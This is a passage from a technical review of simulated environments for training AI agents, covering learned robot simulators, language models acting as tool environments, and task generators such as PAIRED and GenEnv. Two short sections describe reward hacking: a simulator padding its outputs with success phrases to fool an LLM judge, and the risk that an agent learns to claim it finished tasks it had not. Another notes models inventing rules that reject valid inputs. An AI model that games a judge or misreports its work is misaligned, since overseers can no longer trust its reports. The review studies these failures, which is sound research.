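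If the simulator's predictions also serve as the correct answers in training, nothing corrects its errors. Suppose a monster fires 10% of the time in some situation, but the simulator gives it a 5% chance. Its simulations will contain fireballs about 5% of the time, so retraining on them leaves the error in place. Chance can also make the error worse. If each round uses 50 simulated cases, there is about an 8% chance that the first round contains no fireballs. A simulator fitted exactly to those cases would then never generate a fireball again, so it could not recover. Over enough rounds, there is a 95% chance that the simulated monster ends up never firing and a 5% chance that it ends up always firing. Including real recordings in every round would prevent this.

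### Learned simulators for robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now train policies in simulators that predict video, as well as in simulators of simple games. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trains a Minecraft agent in a simulator learned largely from recorded play. In robotics, researchers use many of these simulators to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

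*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how well such a simulator predicts success. It replayed 240 action sequences from four policies on easy and hard versions of three tasks for two-armed robots. People judged whether the predicted videos showed success, and the paper compared their judgements with the outcomes in a physics simulator. Across the 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, the predicted success rate was off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline simulator.

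With ten sequences per combination, those averages correspond to total discrepancies of 17 and 31 outcomes out of 240. The baseline tended to overestimate success because it often showed failed grasps as completed. The line fitted to its predictions puts the success rate at 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds and 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. False successes are therefore most common for weak policies, which have the most to learn. *DreamTrue* largely removed this bias, and its total number of successes was only one too high. But the comparison used a physics simulator instead of real robots, and it didn't train policies in the learned simulator. The gap could grow once training started to exploit the remaining errors.

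Tests on real robots often report the correlation between simulated and real success rates, which can miss such a bias. *WoVR+* (2026) ran 120 simulated and 120 real trials for each of six combinations of task and policy and found a correlation of 0.97. A simulator that added 20 percentage points to every real success rate would still have a perfect correlation. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators made the tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although each combination had only five real trials.

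*WEVO* (2026) trained policies in a learned video simulator and tested them on a real robot. The best learning method succeeded in 75% of 60 trials over three tasks, compared with 48% for reinforcement learning that used the same real data without the simulator. Success in the simulator and on the robot rose together during training, so exploitation of the simulator's errors didn't cancel the gains. However, another learning method reached only 52% with the same simulator.

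Other systems still fail this kind of test. Every ANYmal D simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still, including one that was better than the published simulator at predicting the test physics one step ahead. A likely reason is that the 200 seconds of recordings he started from contain no falls, so a simulator trained only on them has no examples of falling. In a secondary test, taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each simulator was a good way to rank the simulators by the quality of the policies they produced.

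## Language models as simulated environments for training agents

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games before they could simulate one level of Doom. A large language model has already trained on so many web pages, command-line sessions and software manuals that it can imitate a website or a booking tool from a written description. Researchers now use such models to train agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. This saves the work of building and running the software. But a real booking tool looks up its records in a database, and the simulator's only record is the text of the conversation. In some systems, the simulator also decides whether the agent succeeded.

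### What the simulator receives and returns

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define a text world model as a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state as text. During training, the simulator usually has to work out the current state from the history, so the function looks more like this:

next observation = M(instructions, earlier actions and observations, new action)

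Suppose the agent deletes a file in a terminal. The terminal prints nothing, so the only trace of the deletion is the command itself. If the agent lists the folder twenty steps later, the simulator has to find that command in the history and leave the file out of the listing.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, a system in which OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the environment. At every step, o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, the format of the tools' replies, an example trajectory and the history so far, and returns a tool's output or an error message. When the agent finishes or runs out of steps, o4-mini reads the whole trajectory and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

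The simulator has to make up whatever this material leaves out. In one case, the agent requests a customer's profile from an airline's system. The example trajectory doesn't contain the profile, so the simulator makes up an address, a date of birth and a credit card. These details are harmless as long as the simulator returns the same ones the next time the agent requests them.

### A forgotten cancellation

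Suppose a customer has flights booked for Monday and Friday and wants to cancel Monday's. The agent uses the booking tool's command to cancel the customer's next flight, and the simulator correctly replies that the Monday flight is cancelled. But when the agent then requests a list of bookings, the simulator copies the original list, with both flights still on it.

Suppose this happens in all eight attempts at the task. In five of them, the agent relies on the confirmation and finishes. In the other three, it repeats the command to cancel the next flight, and this time the simulator lists only Friday's flight. The simulator then scores the attempts from their transcripts, giving 0 to the five in which the last list still shows the Monday flight and 1 to the three in which it doesn't. On the real system, the second command would have cancelled the Friday flight, which the customer wanted to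 keep.

| Agent's actions | Attempts | Reward in simulation | Advantage | Reward for the same actions on the real system | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels once | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Cancels twice | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |

The update makes the agent more likely to cancel again when a cancelled flight still appears in the list, as it may on a real website that shows an outdated list. If the simulator made this mistake only occasionally, it would mostly add noise to the rewards, but making it in every attempt reverses them.

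A separate judge might not help, because it would read the same false list. A program can inspect a real booking system's database at the end of each attempt, but the simulator has no database to inspect.

### Simia and training in the real environment

Li, Inan and colleagues tested Simia on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks using applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, in two stages. For the first stage, language models wrote 30,000 complete trajectories modelled on 76 single-application tasks. A program repaired or discarded trajectories with broken formatting or nonexistent tools, but it couldn't check whether the simulated replies were right. The researchers then trained the small model on these trajectories as worked examples.

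In the second stage, the model trained on single-application tasks with GRPO for 64 steps. One version trained in OfficeBench's own software and another in the simulation. The final tests used harder OfficeBench tasks that involve two or three applications.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 10.9 | 19.2 |
| Simulated worked examples | 57.8 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
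| Worked examples, then practice in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 | 44.7 |
| Worked examples, then practice in simulation | 64.7 | 34.5 | 49.6 |

Simulated practice did better than real practice, but only by a small number of tasks. Most of the scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51 for two applications and 55 for three. If those are the sizes of the test sets, simulated practice led by two tasks on the 51-task set and about three on the 55-task set. Chance could easily produce a gap of five tasks in 106, so the results suggest that simulated practice was no worse than real practice, but not that it was better.

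If the advantage is real, it may come from better error messages. OfficeBench's software returns short, fixed messages when an action fails. In an example from Li, Inan and colleagues, the simulator's message instead said that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent moved the meeting and earned the reward. Such messages are in effect hints, and developers could test whether simulation itself contributed anything by adding them to the real software.

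Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, which raised the average by 23.4 points before any practice. Simulated practice added another 7. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop, simulated practice added only 1.7 points for one model and 2.7 for another. These gains were not compared with practice in the real environment, because τ²-Bench's own environment also needs a language model to play the customer.

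### Qwen-AgentWorld and deliberately difficult simulations

Simia uses a general model as its simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) instead trained models specifically to simulate terminals, search engines, phones, desktops and other software. Their training data included more than 10 million trajectories recorded in real environments. The larger simulator has 397 billion parameters, and most of the agents that trained in it had 35 billion.

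The simulator's special training made a difference on OpenClaw, a platform where agents do everyday digital work such as scheduling and sorting email. OpenClaw wasn't in the simulator's training data. The Qwen Team generated 4,000 simulated tasks from a small set of real trajectories. After practising on them, an agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one OpenClaw test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as the simulator, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8.

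Even the special simulator wasn't enough for tasks that require many software tools. The Qwen Team compared ordinary simulation with a controlled version, which added written instructions for how the simulator should respond at each step. For example, the instructions could require an occasional tool failure or a search that returns only part of the results.

| Final test, in real environments | Before practice | Ordinary simulation | Controlled simulation |
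|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon (32 applications) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (127 tasks) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

*Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the weak results of ordinary simulation to a lack of grounding, meaning the simulator had too little information about the environment to reply accurately. The controlled version gave the simulator more of this information, including the final state that counts as success. But it also deliberately made the tasks harder, and no run tested the two changes separately. The agent may have improved because the replies were more accurate, because it practised handling failures, or both.

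The Qwen Team also compared simulated practice with practice on a live search engine. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. The simulator wrote the search results and web pages, but the correct answers came from database queries, so they didn't depend on the simulator. The team instructed the simulator to leave the full answer out of the short summaries on the results page, so that the agent would have to open the pages.

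In the final test, WideSearch, agents collect information from the real web and put it in a table. The score, item F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found. Over the first 60 training steps, the score rose from about 34 to 50.3 with simulated practice and to 45.6 with live search.

Agents that practised in simulation also learned to open more pages per task, going from 2.5 to 4. Those that practised with live search went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. The simulation therefore seems to have helped because it differed usefully from a real search engine. Shortening the live engine's summaries might have had the same effect, but the Qwen Team didn't test this. The two groups also can't have practised on the same questions, since a live search engine has no pages about invented facts.

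### Which state changes language models get wrong

Higher scores after training don't show whether a simulator's replies were accurate. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy directly by comparing a language model's predictions with the results of running a program. The test used 400 tool calls from 167 Python environments, such as a fund manager's records and a login system. For each call, the model received the tool's code and the complete state before the call. It had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored state. Both had to match the program's results exactly.

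Seven leading models gave the correct resulting state 97.5% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Letting the models reason before answering barely helped, raising accuracy on these calls to between 19% and 25%. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of state changes.

| Changes to the stored state | Correct state, range across seven models | Correct reply, range across seven models |
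|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 24–100% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

State changes are much harder for models to get right when each requires a separate deduction than when they all follow one pattern, so difficulty depends on more than the number of changes. When a tool blocks ten consecutive dates in a calendar, for example, the state changes in ten places, but each place changes in the same way, and most models get them right.

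Models have the most trouble with new records. For example, a call to return a piece of equipment also adds an entry to a log, and models often leave such entries out. When models failed on calls that made at least three changes and required a new record, they omitted the record 68% to 79% of the time. They also struggled with values that depend on the clock. One tool checks a one-time password and makes five changes, including recording the time. Six of the seven models predicted its reply perfectly, but none predicted the state correctly, and all seven got the time wrong.

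Only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with at least three changes involved a value that depends on the exact time the program runs, which a model can't fairly be expected to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted 48 of the 250 states in this group correctly, or 19%. Counting all its failures with such a value as correct would raise its accuracy to only 42%.

For agent training, the most worrying errors are those that don't appear in the reply. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states on these calls came with a correct reply. An agent that trained with such a simulator would see the error only later, if at all, like the Monday flight in the list of bookings.

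Some models also invented rules. In one test, a tool should have accepted three wildlife sightings, but four models rejected them. Three of the four models treated valid latitudes as invalid. In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its instructions listed the task as in progress.

*EnvSimBench* is easier than simulating an environment for training because the model receives the complete state and the tool's code, which Simia's simulator has to reconstruct from the history and a description. But the test is also harder, because the model must predict every stored value, even those that don't affect the agent. If the agent never sees the log entry for the returned equipment, for example, leaving it out does no harm. We therefore can't infer from the test how many training trajectories contain an error that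 matters.

Models can do much better in simpler environments. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a study in which trained simulators predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in text-based games and similar environments, where there is little to keep track of. Training also helps with the harder predictions in *EnvSimBench*, but only up to a point. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for this purpose got 80% of single changes right in the original test, compared with 72% for the best general model. With five changes, it got 2% right.

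### Single steps and whole procedures

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found that language models handle single steps better than long tasks. They first showed three models the screen before an action and two possible screens after it. The models picked the correct screen 77% to 86% of the time. Since guessing would be right half the time, this is equivalent to knowing the answer in 54% to 72% of cases and guessing the rest.

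The models then had to write a complete plan for a task, such as inserting a screenshot into a document. A language model compared each plan with a reference procedure from a tutorial and accepted 50% to 65% of them. When the models could consult relevant tutorials, it accepted 85% to 95%.

The two tests measure different things, so the drop from one to the other doesn't show how quickly simulation errors build up. Recognizing the right screen is easier than producing it, and a plan can fail because the model chose a bad action, even if it would have predicted the result of each action correctly. The tests were also small, with 100 pairs of screens, judging by the reported percentages, and perhaps as few as 20 plans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, also judged the plans, and its own got the highest scores.

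The gain from the tutorials suggests that the models often lacked facts they could look up, such as which menu in a particular program contains a command. A simulator with the right documentation should therefore invent fewer rules, although documentation won't help it keep track of what the agent did twenty steps ago. Mei and colleagues used their simulator to choose between actions and didn't test its effect on training an agent.

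### When an inaccurate simulator helps and when it harms

An agent can learn a lot from a simulator that gets many facts wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 2.0 on OfficeBench because its reasoning was repetitive and far too long. After training on simulated examples, it scored 44.0. Much of that gain probably came from learning to stop reasoning and call a tool in the right format. Factual errors in the simulation, such as the wrong meetings in a calendar, hardly matter for learning that.

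A simulator can also produce situations that are rare in real software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives the example of a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, where installing a large program fails at the last stage. Setting up many such machines would be tedious, but a simulator needs only a sentence of instructions. The Qwen Team had to discard recordings from real phones, browsers and desktops in which missing files, network errors or checks that the user was human had interrupted the task. An agent that practises only in simulation won't lose attempts to such interruptions, but it won't learn to deal with them unless the simulator imitates them.

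The harm should be greatest when success depends on state that the agent can't see. A simulator needs little more than a mistyped command to write an error message for it, but it has to account for every change a customer has made to list their bookings correctly. Long tasks make this harder because the history grows and earlier mistakes become part of it, so errors can accumulate as they do in learned simulators of robots.

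Letting the simulator assign the reward adds another risk, because it's likely to make the same mistake in its judgement as in its replies. If a database supplied the rewards in the booking example, the agent would earn nothing for cancelling the wrong flight, even if the simulator had shown it a false list. The reported results of the main Simia experiments don't include how often o4-mini's judgements agreed with OfficeBench's own scoring, which would be a simple way to measure this risk.

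A model in training can also learn to exploit a language model that assigns its rewards. When the Qwen Team trained their simulator with another model as the judge, the simulator began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. To limit this, the Qwen Team based a tenth of the reward on programs that checked the predictions, and they instructed the judge to match fixed content exactly. If a simulator also scored the agent training in it, the agent could similarly learn to claim that it had completed a task when it hadn't.

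Direct evidence of harm is scarce. With the specially trained simulator, only the overall score on Tool Decathlon fell, from 32.4 to 31.5, which could be chance. The score on one of MCPMark's six parts also fell after ordinary simulation, from 33.3 to 28.6, but that is probably a difference of one task out of 21. None of these experiments deliberately added state errors to a simulator and measured the effect on an agent, as Egashira and colleagues did with faulty checkers. The published comparisons are also short. Simia's practice lasted 64 steps and the comparison with live search lasted 60, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would eventually learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

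### Environments written as code

A language model can simulate a booking tool by generating each reply itself, or it can write the tool's rules once as a program that a computer runs. Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish these approaches by whether the model or the program produces each new state. The environments in *EnvSimBench* are of the second kind, Python programs that a system called EnvScaler generates automatically.

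A program wouldn't make the mistake in the booking example, because the cancel command would delete the Monday flight from a stored table and the list command would read from the same table. A second program could check the table at the end and assign the reward. Running code also takes much less compute than generating every reply with a language model. In Simia, each task has 16 attempts of up to 40 steps, so one pass through a task can require 640 simulated replies.

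However, a program can consistently apply the wrong rule. Suppose an airline gives no refunds for cancellations within 24 hours of departure, but the model that wrote the program set the limit at 2 hours. Every agent that cancels 10 hours before departure will then get a refund and a reward for it. The state stays consistent from step to step, and the final check passes because the refund is in the table. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because its tasks are only about what a program does, whereas an airline simulation has to match a real airline.

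A language model acting as the simulator might get the refund rule wrong in only some attempts, which would do less harm than getting it wrong every time, but its mistakes aren't always so varied. When the call to return equipment required a particular status, four models in *EnvSimBench* independently predicted the same wrong one, a plausible word that didn't appear in the tool's code. This also shows a limit of the benchmark, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches the generated program, whether or not a real rental company would use that status.

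Running a generated program on test calls can reveal crashes, missing tools and commands that change nothing. A wrong rule is harder to find. If it affects 2% of calls, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including an affected call, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. The checker also needs to know the correct result for that call. If a language model supplies the expected results, it may make the same mistake about refunds as the model that wrote the program. Checking the rule against the airline's actual policy would show whether it is correct, but somebody has to find the policy and compare it with the code for every rule in every environment.

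EnvScaler uses language models for this work. The version that Liu and colleagues tested keeps an environment only if its pass accuracy is at least 85%. This threshold still allows a good number of errors, and because they are in the code, they recur in every trajectory that uses the faulty part.

Liu and colleagues replaced the large models in this process with their own 4-billion-parameter model, which cut costs by more than 90% and raised the number of environments that passed from 191 to 204. They count the 13 additional environments as an improvement, but a more lenient checker would also pass more environments. They acknowledge that the check is partly circular, because their model was trained on data similar to what it judged. Researchers could test whether the additional environments are any good by having people inspect them, or by training agents with and without them and testing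 those agents on real software.

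## Environment generators trained alongside the agent: from PAIRED to GenEnv

Simia's simulator and EnvScaler's programs stay the same while an agent trains on them, so tasks that suit the agent at first can become too easy. A generator that learns from the agent's results can make harder tasks as the agent improves. Like R-Zero's proposer, however, it needs a good estimate of which tasks are just beyond the agent's ability, and that ability changes with every training step.

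### PAIRED and the gap between two agents

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the PAIRED method. Developers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a generator network learns to fill them in. In the paper's mazes, the generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 pieces of wall on a 13-by-13 grid.

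Simpler generators don't produce useful mazes. Walls placed at random rarely form a maze at all, and a generator that earns more when the agent earns less learns to wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the agent that the developers want to train, the protagonist. Both attempt each maze, and the generator's reward is

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

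Strictly, regret is the difference between the protagonist's return and the return of the best possible policy for that maze. The best policy isn't known in advance, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's return instead.

In these mazes, an agent that reaches the goal in M of its T allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9M/T, and an agent that fails earns 0. Suppose T is 250. In a trivial maze, the goal is 10 steps away and both agents walk straight to it. In an impossible maze, walls surround the goal. In a learnable maze, the shortest route takes 50 steps. The antagonist finds it, while the protagonist finds it in one of four attempts.

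| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's average return | Regret | Generator's reward if it only wants the protagonist to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 | −0.964 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.82 | 0.205 | 0.615 | −0.205 |

Regret is highest for the learnable maze, whereas a generator rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would do best with the impossible one. Among mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist always fails, regret is higher for the easier ones. It is 0.82 for a maze with a 50-step route and 0.46 for one with a 150-step route. Once the protagonist masters short routes, the generator has to build longer ones to get any reward, so difficulty rises without a schedule.

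Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on mazes designed by people, including two called Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a failure-seeking generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random walls solved neither. Each percentage comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, so 18% is nine successes.

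### Bad estimates of regret

The estimate is only as good as the antagonist:

estimated regret = true regret − (best possible return − antagonist's return)

If the antagonist also fails the learnable maze, the estimated regret is 0 − 0.205 = −0.205, although the true regret is still 0.615. The generator now receives a lower reward for this maze than for an impossible one, so its reward doesn't encourage it to build the maze that the protagonist most needs.

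The theory has the same weakness. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither agent nor the generator can gain by changing alone, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. They also prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret, but only if the generator and antagonist jointly make the best possible response to it. They note that learning with several agents may never reach an equilibrium.

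Dennis and colleagues worried that an antagonist that stopped improving would limit how complex the mazes could get. They tried replacing it with whichever agent in a small population did best in each maze, but the generated mazes became less complex and the agents did worse on the test mazes. They attribute this to the generator no longer having one consistent antagonist to coordinate with. They saw something similar to a stuck antagonist when they changed how the generator placed objects, and the shortest route through the solved mazes then averaged about 2 steps instead of 15. They suspect that the untrained generator was building mostly impossible mazes, where both agents score zero, so the generator can't learn which changes would help.

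Many later methods dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the protagonist's own records. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates. MaxMC takes the best return the agent has achieved in an environment and subtracts the return its value network predicts. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which results exceed the network's predictions.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested MaxMC and PVL on 2,500 simulated robot layouts spread evenly across success rates. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p), and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to layouts the agent had already mastered.

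They suspect the value network is to blame, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the network to predict its return. Suppose the agent always earns 1 in a layout, but the network predicts 0.6. MaxMC scores the layout 0.4, however often the agent solves it. If the agent solves another layout half the time and the network predicts 0.7, that layout scores 0.3. Training would then favour the layout the agent already solves every time.

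Rutherford and colleagues instead ran the current agent on 5,000 random layouts, kept the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and drew half of the training layouts from them. This method beat the regret-based methods in all four sets of environments. The results are evidence against the estimates of regret but not against regret itself, which worked well where they could calculate it exactly. They didn't compare their method with PAIRED, which uses a second agent to estimate regret.

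Even exact regret can lead the generator to choose poor training environments. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that learning can stall once the agent has reduced its worst-case regret as far as possible. Suppose a maze's goal lies behind one of two identical doors. The best policy for each version of the maze goes straight to the correct door, but an agent that can't tell the versions apart must guess, so some regret always remains. If that regret is 0.4, the generator keeps building this maze and ignores another with a regret of 0.2 that practice could remove.

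### GenEnv's target of one half

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the generator for keeping the agent's success rate near a chosen target, which requires neither a second agent nor a value network. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both the agent and the generator, which the paper calls the environment simulator. Like R-Zero's proposer, this simulator writes whole tasks, with tool descriptions, a goal and a means of scoring the result, such as a checker or a reference answer. Unlike Simia's simulator, it doesn't predict what a tool would return.

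The simulator writes a batch of n tasks, often variations of the same original, and the agent succeeds k times. With p̂ = k/n, the simulator's reward is

reward = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where β controls how quickly the reward falls away from the target. At β = 10, a success rate of 0.5 earns 1, a rate of 0.25 or 0.75 earns 0.54, and a rate of 0 or 1 earns 0.08.

In each epoch, the agent attempts the new tasks and GRPO updates it. GenEnv then fine-tunes the simulator on its own task texts, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. A penalty keeps the simulator close to its original version. GenEnv also stores valid attempts from every epoch for later training, so the agent keeps practising earlier skills.

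GenEnv excludes a batch from the simulator's update if its success rate is more than 0.1 from the target. This filter matters more than the shape of the reward. At β = 10, a batch with a success rate of 0.5 gets only about 10% more weight than one at 0.4, while a batch at 0.3 gets none.

The filter can also select batches by luck. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at 0.138. If each batch had four tasks, only batches with exactly two successes would pass, and a batch with a true success rate of 0.138 would do so about 8% of the time. The simulator would then learn to imitate very hard tasks on which the agent happened to do well. Larger batches would reduce this problem.

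### The ranking guarantee

Guo and colleagues prove that, with enough attempts, the reward ranks types of task by how close they are to the target. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the distances of two true success rates from 0.5, with Δ₁ the smaller, and let n be the number of attempts at each. The probability that the closer type fails to earn the higher reward is at most

4 exp(−2(Δ₂ − Δ₁)²n/9)

Suppose the true success rates are 0.5 and 0.8, so the distances differ by 0.3. The bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until n reaches 70, and it falls below 5% only at n = 220. The bound is loose, but small samples do cause many errors. With four attempts at each type, the ranking is reversed 15% of the time and tied 33%.

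The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that every attempt at a given type of task has the same chance of success, so it treats the agent as fixed and the tasks within a type as equally hard. It assumes nothing about whether the tasks make sense, because it concerns only how often the agent succeeds. It also does not show that the simulator will learn to write the highest-ranked tasks.

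### GenEnv's results

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B before training | Best other 7B model | GenEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 14.2 | 18.7 | 54.5 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank (using tools) | 61.6 | 65.3 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 14.3 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Average | 33.0 | 34.7 | 53.6 |

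Guo and colleagues scored individual steps or turns on ALFWorld and BFCL, so the large gains there don't show that the agent can finish long tasks. Most of the other 7B models were built for web search or for reasoning with tools, so comparing the agent with them is not a good test of the simulator's reward.

Comparisons with altered versions of GenEnv are more useful. One version generated new tasks every epoch but never trained the simulator. Full GenEnv beat it by 12.3% on BFCL validation tasks, which is the best evidence that rewarding the simulator helps. GenEnv also scored 0.458, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on a fixed set of tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

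Guo and colleagues describe this last result as better performance with 3.3 times less data, but they count only GenEnv's 544 original examples, not the tasks it generates during training. The version with an untrained simulator writes four variations of each example per epoch. If full GenEnv does the same, it generates about 21,760 tasks over ten epochs, far more than the 1,777 examples in the Gemini set. GenEnv may still have saved money by using a smaller model to write tasks.

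### Whether success near one half means good calibration

During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 0.138, then stayed mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator matched the tasks to the agent's ability. But GenEnv measures success across a batch of different tasks, and very different batches can average 0.5.

| Batch of tasks | Batch success rate | Simulator's reward | Signal for the agent |
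|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves each task half the time | 0.5 | 1 | Useful |
| Half are trivial, and half have wrong reference answers | 0.5 | 1 | None, if attempts at each task all score alike |
| The agent has mastered every task, but the scoring is random | 0.5 | 1 | Noise |

An inconsistent simulator can therefore look well calibrated. If it writes tools that behave differently in the instructions and the reference answer, even a capable agent will fail some of the tasks no matter what it does. As the agent improves on the sound tasks, continuing to include some broken ones helps the simulator stay near its target.

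We would also expect the rise from 0.138 to about 0.5 if the agent improved while the tasks stayed the same. As evidence that the tasks got harder, Guo and colleagues report that the length of the agent's required responses grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth epoch. Harder tasks often need longer responses, but so do tasks with more details to copy.

The simulator was probably not completely broken, because the agent improved on outside benchmarks and the share of tasks it never solved fell faster than with the untrained simulator. However, the share of tasks it always solved also rose, and those tasks provide no training signal for GRPO. Guo and colleagues do not report checking whether the generated tasks and answers were correct. An audit like the one Li, Huang and colleagues ran on R-Zero's questions, combined with repeated attempts at individual tasks, would distinguish the cases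 in the table.

### Learning against a moving target

GenEnv measures the agent's success, updates the agent, and then trains the simulator on the measurement from before the update. The simulator is therefore always trained to suit an earlier version of the agent. A delay of one update may not matter much, but a longer one can. If the agent's solve rate on a task rises from 0.5 to 0.9 before the task comes up again, the chance that eight attempts all get the same score rises from 1% to 43%.

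Two learners can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose players A and B each play one move in rock-paper-scissors and take turns learning the best reply to the other. A starts with rock and B with scissors. B switches to paper, A to scissors, B to rock, A to paper, B to scissors and A to rock. After six updates, both are back where they started. Each update turned a loss into a win, but neither player got better against an opponent who picks moves at random.

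Smaller updates don't necessarily solve this. In one of the simplest games of this kind, one player adjusts a number x to raise the product xy, while the other adjusts y to lower it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with step size s, each update multiplies their distance from that point by √(1 + s²). With s = 0.1, they are about 64% further away after 100 updates.

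A generator and an agent can cycle in a similar way if the agent forgets. Suppose the generator moves from file tasks to calendar tasks once the agent masters files. If learning calendar tasks makes the agent worse at file tasks, those become suitably difficult again and the generator returns to them. The success rate could stay near 0.5 without lasting progress. A fixed test would reveal this, because its tasks don't change with the agent. GenEnv's validation score rose and then levelled off over ten epochs, with no sign of such a cycle. The stored attempts from earlier epochs should also make one less likely.

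SPIRAL (2025) found another reason self-play can become unstable. In SPIRAL, a language model plays two-player games, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, against the current version of itself. One player's gain is the other's loss, and a single network learns from both sides.

The two players may not have equal chances of winning. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average reward is 0.4 for the first player, −0.4 for the second, and 0 overall. If training compares every result with the overall average, it reinforces much of what the model does when it moves first and discourages much of what it does when it moves second, whether or not the moves were good. SPIRAL keeps a separate running average, or baseline, for each role in each game. In this example, a win then counts for +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the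 second.

Without separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and after about 200 training steps it was giving moves with almost none. The arithmetic above doesn't predict such a severe effect. Over many games, the unfair credit within each role averages out, so a shared baseline adds noise without changing the average update. In this example, separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.84, though the difference would be much larger in a more lopsided game. SPIRAL's result is evidence that sharing a baseline between roles can destabilise training, but not that its players were cycling through the same strategies. Absolute Zero also averages scores separately for each role and type of task.

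### Keeping environments the agent sometimes solves

The most direct way to handle outdated estimates is to test each new environment on the current agent before training on it. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that look for objects in simulated houses. Its system, WEDGE, compares an agent's successes and failures. A language model suggests measurable features that might explain the failures, such as how visible the object is, and the system keeps those that predict failure on recorded attempts. It then moves objects, changes starting points or builds new layouts to create houses with the feature that is most difficult for the agent.

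WEDGE has the current agent attempt each new house five times and keeps the house if the agent succeeds two or three times. A house with a true solve rate of p is kept with probability 10p²(1 − p)², which is 63% at a solve rate of 0.5, 26% at 0.2 and 8% at 0.1. The test therefore throws away over a third of the ideal houses, but it removes most of the others.

For one agent, 668 of the 4,215 houses with the right feature passed, or 16%. Training on these raised its success rate from 82.1% to 85.4%, while training on all 4,215 raised it to 84.4%. That one-point difference is about 15 of the 1,550 test episodes, which could easily be chance. Choosing the right feature seems to have mattered more than testing the houses. The agent reached 82.3% with 668 houses chosen at random and 82.4% with the 668 hardest.

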